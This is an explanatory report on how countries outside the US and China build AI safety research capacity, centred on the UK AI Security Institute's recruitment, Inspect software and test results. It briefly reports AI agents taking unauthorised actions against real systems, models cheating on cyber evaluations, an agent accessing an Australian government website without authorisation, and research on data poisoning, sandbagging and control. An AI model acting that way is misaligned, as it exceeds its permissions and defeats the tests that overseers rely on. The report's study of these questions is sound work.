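# Building independent AI safety research capacity outside the leading AI nations

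## What is independent AI safety research capacity, and why would a middle power want it?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A country has independent capacity when researchers there can study the most capable systems, reach their own conclusions and publish them, regardless of what the companies that built those systems prefer. For most countries, this means studying systems built abroad.

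AI safety research has two main branches, alignment and evaluation. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. For example, they might train a model to pursue a hidden goal, then see whether colleagues who know nothing about the goal can find it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators may attack a model to try to get past its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. They may also run an uplift study, which measures how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

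Such tests sometimes reveal behaviour nobody was looking for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

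AISI is an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI. It was the first such body, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

### Who builds the models

As of late 2026, the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, come from the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American developers. Chinese developers release near-frontier models as open-weight models, so anyone with enough computing power can download the trained parameters and study them. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, a broader category than frontier models. For 2025 the list had 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean, according to Korean ministry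 figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

A middle power is, loosely, a country or bloc with money, talent or market weight that is not one of those two leaders. Schwab and colleagues use a stricter definition to compare laws. Their AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model's creation, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some control over how people use the model. A country meets the first condition if no developer headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in a 2025 Californian statute. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere release general-purpose models, but both companies' estimated training computation is below the threshold.

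The UK is also among the twenty, and it is arguably a harder case than either. Google DeepMind, which works on Google's frontier Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. The UK therefore hosts a frontier developer if judged by location, but not if judged by ownership. British ministers have accepted the "middle power" label. In April 2026 the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also treats the UK as a middle power.

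### What capacity consists of

Capacity has five parts: people, access to models, computing power, money and a mandate. A recruitment drive supplies the people, but a major question for a government trying to build capacity by hiring is whether the other four will follow.

Independent safety research capacity requires researchers who can design tests that a model's developer would find hard to dismiss. Companies pay these researchers more than governments do, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting strong technical staff to the civil service despite lower salaries.

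Anyone can query a released model, and researchers can also examine the inner workings of open-weight models. The most useful kind of access is pre-deployment access, a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it. But Schwab and colleagues note that outside evaluators describe this access as inconsistent and lasting only days.

Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, but the hardware comes from the same few suppliers. Noetra, a Japanese venture building models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings points out that relying on Nvidia exposes Noetra to American jurisdiction, so a country that owns its machines can still depend on the US government to get more.

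Brookings expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026. A government that only wants to check models doesn't need to match that spending, but it does have to hire in the same labour market as those companies.

A mandate, the least visible part of this capacity, determines what a body may study, whom it tells, and what can happen next. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's European AI Office has the power to act on its findings. AISI has no statutory mandate.

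Schwab and colleagues conclude that bodies outside the EU lack authority rather than capability, but this goes further than their evidence. They coded the powers each body holds on paper and, as they acknowledge, did not record whether it has the staff, budget or technical skill to use them. An institute could easily lack both authority and capability.

### Independent of whom?

Independence from AI companies is the most familiar kind. Without it, developers assess their own models. This is still the norm, as 90 of the 136 provisions provide for self-assessment, while 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. A national institute offers a second opinion, but a weaker one if it must stay on good terms with a developer to get access to the next model.

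Independence from foreign governments became a practical concern in June 2026, when an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user until the controls were lifted, as Brookings recounts. A foreign research team halfway through a study of either model would have suddenly lost access, through no decision of its own government or the developer. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) adds that officials suspect AISI's own access now depends partly on Washington.

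Independence also means freedom from the politics of one's own government. The ministry that funds an institute can redirect its work, or prefer that it keep quiet about a company the country is trying to attract. Elections can also affect mandates. In Chile, a bill that would create four mandatory evaluation duties has been before the legislature since 2024, and two experts told Schwab and colleagues that the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported advancing it.

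A country may have to trade one kind of independence for another. A law compelling companies to hand over their models would make an institute less dependent on their goodwill but more dependent on the ministers who enforce the law. A charity-funded laboratory avoids depending on ministers but relies on its donors instead.

### Credibility and speed

A body can have staff, computers and a budget and still produce work that nobody uses. Four tests help to tell whether the work is credible:

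- Developers act on the findings. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write; what counts for this test is whether the developers then fixed them.
- Other researchers reuse the methods. This is a good sign because it is voluntary, and because a flawed test tends to fail in other people's hands.
- Unwelcome results get published, whether the embarrassment falls on a company, a minister or the institute itself. AISI's account of the nineteen agent events is a point in its favour, since they happened during its own tests.
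- Tests happen early enough to matter. Among the duties to assess large-scale risks that Schwab and colleagues catalogued, fewer than one in three apply before a model's release.

"Quickly" can reasonably mean about two years from the decision to build capacity to the first useful results. A doctorate usually takes longer, so a country that wants results by then has to hire people who are already trained. A programme that takes much more than two years risks perfecting its tests on models that nobody uses any more.

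### The case for building it

The Astralis Foundation recently made the case for this capacity in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals run with Macroscopic Ventures that closed on 23 October 2026. The call offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, which is enough for roughly five to a hundred projects. That could start a number of small teams, but it would not pay for many national institutes.

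Astralis argues that AI systems able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, perhaps much sooner. In its view, each generation could then build the next at growing speed, and the dangers would include new biological and cyber weapons, unchecked power for whoever controls the systems, and systems that escape human control. It also argues that the US or China will almost certainly build the first of these systems, but that other countries would live with the consequences and could contribute through their parts of the chip supply chain, capital, diplomatic influence, capable governments and trained people. By other countries, Astralis mainly means rich ones such as the UK, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with blocs like the EU.

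Two of the jobs it proposes for them bear directly on research capacity. One is evaluating American and Chinese models as independent third parties, and the other is verifying agreements as neutral parties. If the United States and China agreed to limit some kind of AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would readily admit the other's inspectors. Both might accept technicians from a third country.

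Astralis cites as precedents the EU's AI Act, the British institute that other countries copied, and the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda on which American and Chinese scientists worked together. These are real achievements in writing rules, building institutions and bringing people together, but none of them shows a middle power checking a great power's compliance.

Verifiers also need an agreement to verify. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) judges global coordination on AI close to impossible under present conditions, and advises states to prepare for a crisis that might change those conditions. Another Chatham House paper, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), is more hopeful that Britain could use its G20 presidency to promote global guardrails, but adds that Britain needs the support of the US and China. So a country training verifiers today is preparing them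 for a job that may never exist. That can still be sensible, since nobody could assemble such a team in the week after a crisis.

Evaluation is also useful without a treaty, because governments buy these models and run services on them. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires testing before a generative AI system goes into use and again after any major update, and someone must be able to judge the results. The online essay *Middle powers in AI governance* suggests that, because catching up in conventional safety research is expensive, middle powers could instead fund things that no single actor now provides, such as data on AI incidents, auditing systems and outside monitoring of the laboratories.

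### Leicht's objection

In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates have given these countries the wrong task. He says advocates treat middle powers as a means of changing how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that this does not work. His main example is the EU's AI Act. Its enforcement has slipped repeatedly, and he expects frontier developers to ask the US administration for help whenever a rule becomes burdensome. He sees no way that Washington would let another country dictate its AI policy. He argues that foreign rules for technology worked best when mid-level officials could settle them quietly, and that AI is now far too prominent for that.

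He also thinks the effort does harm, because it lets American opponents dismiss safety as a European import and makes governments at home wary of advisers who would use scarce national leverage for a global cause. He wants advocates to help their own countries instead by building defences against misuse, protecting workers and public finances from an economic shock, and writing serious national AI strategies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the companion argument that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adopting AI well.

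Only part of Leicht's argument counts against research capacity. He specifically criticizes regulation, lobbying, treaties and schemes to force concessions from Washington, but not model testing, and a country can hardly defend itself against misuse without knowing what the models can do. His point about scarcity is harder to answer. He says the movement has limited money and few capable people, so every researcher who works on influencing foreign developers is one fewer working to protect the home population.

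Schwab and colleagues answer that governments have already made the shift Leicht recommends. Most of what the twenty jurisdictions have enacted concerns how people buy, deploy and use AI, and very little applies to developers. This is a good reply about legislatures, but it works poorly for advocates, whom Leicht was addressing. Anthonio Oladimeji, responding from Nigeria in an online forum, rejects the division itself, arguing that a Nigerian official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians better and will have more to offer at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where governments negotiate over communications technology. That is a persuasive case for general expertise, but it does less to settle where a particular scientist should spend the next two years.

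Others dispute that middle powers are weak. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, another forum essay, argues that they could withhold chips and diplomatic support, and turn to China, if the US denied them access to frontier AI. Leicht accepts that the countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it economically suicidal. Brookings also advises middle powers against using their supply-chain positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

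Leicht allowed that middle powers might one day affect AI development again if they first became strong by pursuing their own interests. In a later interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he urged them to band together and build their own frontier models. The blogger guywj, who admires Leicht's analysis but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing, writes in *The Future's Not Set* that Leicht puts the cost of a frontier laboratory outside the US at $500 billion. An evaluation institute would cost far less.

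The two camps are also closer than the polemics suggest. Leicht asked funders to issue calls for proposals on middle-power strategy, and Astralis lists him among its advisers. Astralis's call covers building leverage and helping the great powers coordinate, so it includes both work he favours and work he doubts.

For a government deciding whom to hire, the disagreement is mostly about the researchers' purpose. A team that advises its own ministries on misuse and procurement can do a lot with models already on the market, but a team meant to change what an American company releases needs access to the model before its release.

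## How did Britain hire more than 100 technical staff, and what did they produce?

AISI is probably the best-documented attempt by a middle power to build a team that tests models before release. It grew from nothing to more than 100 technical staff in under three years.

### Growth and budget

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that started around June 2023. According to progress reports from the AI Security Institute, the taskforce spent its first eleven weeks recruiting professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board that included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. By the end of October it had hired leaders from OpenAI and Humane Intelligence and tripled its research team's capacity. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

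In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) reported that it had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30. It is unclear whether it met the target, because *Our First Year*, a November 2024 review of AISI's work by its director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, gave no headcount. The next official count was over 100 technical staff, in the annual report for the year to March 2026 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), the ministry that housed AISI.

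These figures suggest that AISI grew at a fairly steady pace, gaining about 30 technical staff in its first eleven months and about 70 in the next 22, or roughly three a month in both periods, net of departures. It grew faster than that if it passed 100 well before March 2026. The AI minister still gave the number of experts as "over a hundred" in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), so the public numbers don't show whether AISI is still growing.

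AISI started with a promise of £100 million, as BusinessCloud reported, and the government pledged £240 million more in its 2025 Spending Review, according to Out-Law News. The AI Security Institute's *About* page now lists its funding as £66 million per financial year. In October 2026 the Chancellor promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly two years' funding at the current rate.

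### Getting round open competition

British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule and can also waive it. Stuart (2024), who heads the Commission, explained in a letter to departments that they can request a waiver under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 if the needs of the civil service justify it. In the year to March 2025, departments made only about 7% of their appointments (4,498 people) by exception, according to the Commission.

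AISI went to the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), DSIT argued in its business case that the team had to start quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the rest of government did not have people with the necessary skills. The Commission accepted this and worked with AISI to pilot what it calls class approvals.

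For its most senior or best-paid jobs, a department normally needs the Commission's permission for each exception, which means choosing a candidate and then waiting. Under a class approval, the department and the Commission agree the conditions first. They settle which types of role qualify and how the department will assess candidates, and the department can then appoint anyone who meets the conditions without asking again. (A related device, the bulk approval, covers a group of people whom the department has already named.)

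The Commission first let AISI make a small number of appointments this way, required technical and behavioural interviews, and monitored AISI's reports on whom it had hired. Once satisfied, it expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior roles, so outsiders can check how departments use them. It has since offered class approvals to other organisations, which suggests that the Commission, at least, thinks the pilot worked.

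The AI Security Institute (AISI) still puts candidates through a fairly demanding process. According to its *Careers* page, technical applicants submit a CV and a short written statement, then complete one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews, including a conversation with AISI's leadership. They don't have to answer in the rigid formats that civil service interviewers often expect. The Commission says candidates expect hiring to take a week, but doesn't say how long AISI takes. Up to six assessments and interviews would be hard to fit into a week.

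Class approvals also can't explain how AISI hired its first 23 researchers, who were already in post by early February 2024, only weeks into the year in which AISI approached the Commission. Notices on WiredGov show that in January 2024 AISI was advertising for team leads, engineers and scientists through the ordinary Civil Service Jobs website. The pilot probably mattered more for growing from 30 to 100 than for hiring the first researchers.

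### Pay, visas and senior hires

AISI splits technical pay into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". In one advert, copied by the job site Taffin, the package was £65,000 to £75,000 with a base salary of £35,720, so the allowance made up about half. Salaries go up to £145,000, according to an AISI vacancy listed by Effective Altruism. According to an advert on JobLeads, the role is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. The allowance lets AISI nearly double what it offers a specialist without raising the base salary of everyone else at that grade.

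Staff can spend the allowance however they like, but it doesn't count towards their pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, or about £10,300 a year for someone on £35,720. That is a large contribution, but only about half what the same rate would give on the full package.

These salaries are still below private-sector pay, so AISI also has to compete on the work itself. It offers access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines and opportunities to publish. This appeals to safety researchers who want to study unreleased models, because they would otherwise usually have to work for the companies that made them.

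AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, and it sponsors their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the normal civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or a permanent right to live in the UK. Some technical roles require security vetting, however, so AISI has to find most of its staff for the most sensitive work in the UK. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. According to an advert for a research scientist in chemical and biological risks, in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* listing, the vetting largely restricts that post to UK nationals.

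AISI recruited well-known people early and used them to attract others. By May 2024 its research directors were Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, and its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI. AISI presented them as "great minds" its researchers could work with. In October 2024, Irving published a post on why he had joined and why other technical people should join too. A later advert, Tech Nation's *Research Director*, promised applicants they would shape strategy with Irving and Leung.

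This was sensible, because good researchers tend to care who their colleagues are. It is harder to say how many people it brought in, because nobody can separate the effect of famous colleagues from that of the mission, the model access or the visa. AISI has had to keep making such appointments, since Irving and Gal have left those posts and Leung went part-time in September 2026. One of its current research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind.

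In May 2024, AISI also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire from Silicon Valley and partly to work with the American safety institute.

### The 24-month contracts

Hiring quickly meant the jobs were temporary. The Civil Service Commission's letter to departments refers to initial approval for periods of up to two years. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments for April to September 2025, all for the full 24 months. These jobs ranged from software engineer to head of a research area.

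The list covers only jobs at or above the second pay band of the senior civil service, which is normally the level of a director in a ministry. Software engineers are on it because the Commission counts salary as well as rank. The list omits lower-paid staff and people whose names the government keeps confidential, so it doesn't prove that everyone at AISI is temporary. But it includes some of the people AISI would find hardest to replace, and their terms start to run out in spring 2027. AISI will then have to seek extensions for these staff, appoint them through an open competition, or lose them.

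A two-year contract is also awkward for research. Someone who spends six months learning the job and a year on a study has only six months left to follow up the results. The contract length fits particularly badly with the vetting rules, because a researcher who moves to London from abroad to take the job would usually qualify for the lower levels of clearance just as the contract ends.

Short terms do have advantages, though. A professor can take two years' leave from a university, and an engineer may accept a pay cut for two years but not for ten. A new institute also can't be sure which skills it will need in three years. Short terms help a government build a team quickly, but it will still have to work out how to keep that team later.

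### Inspect and other tools

AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, a free software package for evaluating language models. AISI released the code in spring 2024, when it had only about 30 technical staff. An evaluator gives Inspect a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a scoring method, and Inspect runs the tasks on the evaluator's chosen model. It can let the model use tools or hold a long conversation, and can have a second model grade the answers. Without such a package, each team would have to write and debug all of this before it could test a model, and two teams could get different results because their software worked differently.

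In November 2024 AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations to Inspect, and Ilott and Leung reported that other governments and some leading developers were already using the software. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri count several national safety institutes and independent evaluators among its users, including some in the United States. They also think British firms have an advantage because they can work with the team that maintains Inspect and recruit people who already know it.

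AISI has built other tools around Inspect. One toolkit runs AI agents in a sealed environment, another supports cyber evaluations, and a third, ControlArena, helps researchers test ways of restraining a model that may be working against its operators. In June 2026, AISI released parts of the wider software its researchers use. A new institute could save months of engineering by starting with these tools.

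### Tests, findings and grants

AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by the end of 2025. It uses automated tests with hundreds of questions to assess a model's abilities quickly, then has specialists probe the model in more depth. It also runs uplift studies with novices. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations, one of a Claude model from Anthropic and one of OpenAI's o1.

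In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised two years of this testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report found that the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023. In cyber security, models had progressed from apprentice-level tasks to some that usually require ten years' experience. AISI's testers also found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system they tested, although some safeguards had become much harder to break.

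Few governments had such a record, and producing one takes years of consistent testing. But the levels soon went out of date. By May 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Blog* was reporting that the length of cyber tasks that models could finish alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded AISI's earlier trends. This is a good reason to set up a permanent team rather than run a one-off study.

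Some of the work is closer to academic science. AISI's researchers published an experiment on AI persuasion, with more than 76,000 participants, in *Science*. With Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they studied how corrupted training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model. Beaumont (2025), writing as AISI's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, calls this study the largest of its kind to date. Other projects have tested ways of catching models that deliberately underperform and examined whether models would sabotage safety research.

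AISI also funds research elsewhere. In April 2025 it awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for work on making society more resilient to AI. Its Alignment Project announced 60 projects in February 2026, when new partners brought the fund to £27 million. AISI puts its own grant funding at more than £15 million. Grants partly make up for the limits of recruitment because they can reach researchers who would never move to London or join a civil service. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI's technical staff are its most critical asset and warn against stretching them by turning the institute into a research funder.

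### Is the work credible?

AISI does best on the reuse of its methods, where its Inspect software earns it a clear pass. But an institute can trust AISI's software without trusting its conclusions, so this is better evidence of good engineering than of good judgement.

The evidence that developers act on AISI's findings is good but one-sided. Beaumont says that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that AISI helped to fix critical ones. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, Narayan also credited AISI's testing with finding many vulnerabilities. Both men spoke for the government, which funds AISI, and Beaumont doesn't say how many of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed.

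AISI passes the test, but only on its easier half, because fixing a broken safeguard is also in a company's own interest. The harder half would be a developer delaying a release on AISI's advice, and neither Beaumont's review nor Ilott and Leung's mentions a case of this.

AISI has published a surprising amount that embarrasses either itself or AI companies. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which casts some doubt on its scores. After its report on the nineteen agent events, it published a list of security changes and the work still to do, then an investigation of why the model had acted without authorisation. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulated tests more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

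Ilott and Leung say AISI cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. That is reasonable for research on weapons, but outsiders can't see how much AISI holds back or check whether it also withholds results that are merely inconvenient. AISI passes with that reservation.

AISI was testing models before release by February 2024, about eight months after the taskforce began and well within a two-year standard for speed. But its early access depends on companies' goodwill, and AISI lost that access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House intervened. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, but it has not yet done so.

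### What another country could copy

Some of Britain's advantages are hard to reproduce. London already had Google DeepMind, founded there in 2010, so AISI could hire AI researchers who already lived nearby. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a cluster of think tanks and testing firms, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and Apollo Research, that grew up around AISI and the Bletchley summit. The causation surely runs both ways, because an institute is also easier to build in a city with this many specialists.

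The English language also helps recruitment. Most AI research is done in English, so an engineer from California or India can start at AISI without learning a new language. Canada, Australia and Singapore share this advantage, but Japan and South Korea mostly don't.

Political support came early and survived changes of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up AISI (DSIT, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023), and Labour governments have since increased its funding. Another country could match that support with enough determination, but not the advantage of being first. In 2023, a researcher who wanted to test frontier models for a government had almost nowhere else to go, which is no longer true.

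Other countries should find the hiring method easier to copy. British law had allowed the exception since 2010, so AISI only had to persuade a regulator to apply it to a category of jobs. A country with a similar clause in its civil service law could do the same within months, while others might have to legislate first or put their institutes outside the civil service. The allowance is even easier to copy, and so is opening technical roles to foreigners, at least for work that doesn't need security clearance.

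Salaries are not the main obstacle. If the average technical package were £105,000, the midpoint of AISI's advertised range, 100 people would cost about £10.5 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes, or around 16% of AISI's annual funding. AISI also has priority access to British public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which a smaller country would struggle to provide.

But a newcomer wouldn't have to start at that scale. AISI was testing unreleased models when it had 23 researchers, and it had about 30 when it released Inspect. At the same average salary, 30 people would cost a little over £3 million a year. Many middle powers could afford that, but they would also need developers to give them models to test.

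## How far have other countries got?

Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India and the EU set up an AI safety institute or an equivalent body within fifteen months of the Bletchley summit. Australia and Germany have since followed. None has published a testing record close to AISI's, and most began with existing staff from a ministry, agency or university.

These governments have used three models. Some want a central laboratory like AISI, where the government employs the scientists who run the tests. Canada keeps a small office and pays university researchers to do much of the work. France and India use their institutes to coordinate existing organisations. Only a central laboratory needs a large recruitment drive, so a government that chooses one of the other models can start sooner, but it depends on the interests and spare time of people employed elsewhere.

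### Canada's grants to universities

Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024, with C$50 million it had promised that April (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). The federal innovation department leads the institute. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, runs projects that ministers and officials ask for. CIFAR, a research charity that also manages much of Canada's national AI strategy, awards grants to outside researchers.

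*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR received C$27 million for AI safety research. In 2025 it awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects involving more than 55 experts. The average of C$200,000 per project is enough to support a professor's small team for a year or two, but not to hire a new research group.

The approach suits Canada because it already had the researchers. Since 2017 the government has built up AI research around three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. By May 2026 it was supporting 143 AI chairs, according to The Logic (2026). CIFAR announced its first safety grants in June 2025, seven months after the launch, and researchers could take them without moving or joining the civil service.

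The drawback is that the government mostly gets research on what the country's professors already study. Davidson's examples include a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns and a project at Mila on protecting vulnerable people from companion chatbots. CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* adds two research networks from November 2025, one on AI-generated evidence in court and the other on inequality between languages. These subjects are worthwhile, but they have little to do with whether a frontier model would deceive its operators, even though the programme's remit includes loss of human control.

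The Vector Institute compared how reliable and accurate 11 leading models were, which is closer to what AISI does. It also helped AISI and the British non-profit Arcadia Impact create Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that run on AISI's Inspect software. A university-linked group can therefore do useful evaluation work without being part of a national laboratory, at least on models that anyone can use.

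Canada has funded alignment research through a British programme. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that the institute put C$1 million into AISI's Alignment Project and that Yoshua Bengio joined the project's advisory board. The money supports four Canadian projects at up to C$165,000 a year each, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. At the full rate, it would last about eighteen months. By joining an existing fund, Canada avoided having to build its own process for finding and judging alignment proposals.

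Much less is public about the Canadian AI Safety Institute's own staff, and its web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, gives no staff number. At the launch, a senior official told The Logic that Ottawa had not decided whether to seek to test models before release. The page mentions joint tests with foreign partners but not access to models before release. The institute published its first blog post, on what information evaluators should share, in July 2026, twenty months after it opened.

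Grants alone are unlikely to get Canada early access to AI models. A developer would have to trust an unreleased model to a university department with many students and visitors, where careers depend on publishing. A government office could sign a confidentiality agreement and bring in academics for each test, but it would need enough technical staff of its own to plan the work and protect the model.

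### LawZero

Bengio also launched a laboratory outside government, the Montréal non-profit LawZero, in June 2025. Donors including Schmidt Sciences and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave about $30 million (roughly C$41 million) to start it, not far short of the total the government had promised its institute.

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a design for a system that only explains and predicts. Most developers are instead building agents, which pursue goals. Scientist AI would use its data to form several competing theories of how some part of the world works. When asked a question, it would weigh what each theory implied and answer with a probability.

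One use of Scientist AI would be as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block it if the chance was above a set limit. Its developers hope that a system with no goals of its own would have no reason to mislead the people relying on it.

Few government institutes attempt this kind of alignment research, which involves designing a different sort of AI rather than only testing what companies make. It is also a much bigger gamble, because the guardrail would have to predict the consequences of an action about as well as the agent does, and the agents come from companies that spend billions. A predictor might also be less harmless than it looks once somebody connects it to tools and lets it choose what to investigate.

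LawZero has some advantages in recruiting. It doesn't have to follow civil service pay scales or wait for a minister to approve its agenda, and researchers there can work with Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited scientists. But few countries have a scientist of his standing, so most governments would struggle to offer the same attraction.

### Australia's small laboratory

Australia is trying to build its own testing team on a small budget. The government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025 and expected it to start in early 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*. An internal plan released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) set out how the department would take on technical staff, install computer systems and then start testing. It listed the computer systems and their security as risks.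 In late May 2026, the department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established".

The institute has A$29.9 million over four years, with only A$3.5 million in the first, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. That averages about A$7.5 million a year, one-sixteenth of the A$120 million she gives for AISI. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, told senators that the capability would grow over time and that the department was still recruiting. The department chose Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, to lead the institute.

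By July 2026, Australia's AI Safety Institute was working with the Gradient Institute, an independent research organisation, on the risks of many AI agents interacting, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). According to its *About us* page, the institute also has in-house technical specialists, but the page does not give their number. So far, the institute seems to combine a small central team with research by existing organisations, which is probably sensible at this budget.

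An incident in Australia also showed the limits of relying on an institute alone. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes health insurance statistics and took information without authorisation. OpenAI told the government in September, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for a regulator that would enforce safety standards on frontier developers, including rapid incident reporting.

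More evaluators would not necessarily have helped, because OpenAI owned the agent and knew about the problem first. A legal duty to report might have saved most of those three months. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, also recommended exploring secondments and staff exchanges with frontier companies. These would give officials experience that is hard to get elsewhere in Australia, but the government would have to keep staff on loan from a company away from tests of that company's models.

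### Coordinators and hosts

In January 2025, France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). The institute brings together the cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory, and a government team that studies digital platforms, without creating a new legal body. In the same month, India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a central hub for work done by universities and other research bodies.

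Other countries put a new institute inside an existing organisation. Japan chose its Information-technology Promotion Agency and involved a range of ministries. South Korea chose the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which was already doing related research. Because their hosts do research, the Singaporean and Korean bodies are closer to small laboratories, but they took their buildings, administration and some of their expertise from those hosts.

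This pattern goes beyond safety institutes. Schwab and colleagues found that, across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, four in five of the bodies now governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. Using an existing body is quick, and its experts already know how to test software, secure networks or measure things accurately. But a coordinator can't direct people who report to someone else, and a government may count the same cyber specialist twice, once at the old agency and again at the new institute.

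Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up a coordinating body, the German AI Safety and Security Institute, more than two years after Germany endorsed the idea at the Seoul summit. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute began as a "nucleus" drawn from two agencies, one for cyber security and one for telecoms and other networks. A government spokesperson said the nucleus was operating by early August, about two months after the decision.

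But both agencies also have enforcement powers. If a developer shared confidential information with the institute, the network agency might use it to ask the European Commission to take action. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should share only general findings about risks with the two agencies and withhold what it learns about a particular developer. That would protect trust, but it would be hard to do while the institute consists of the agencies' own staff.

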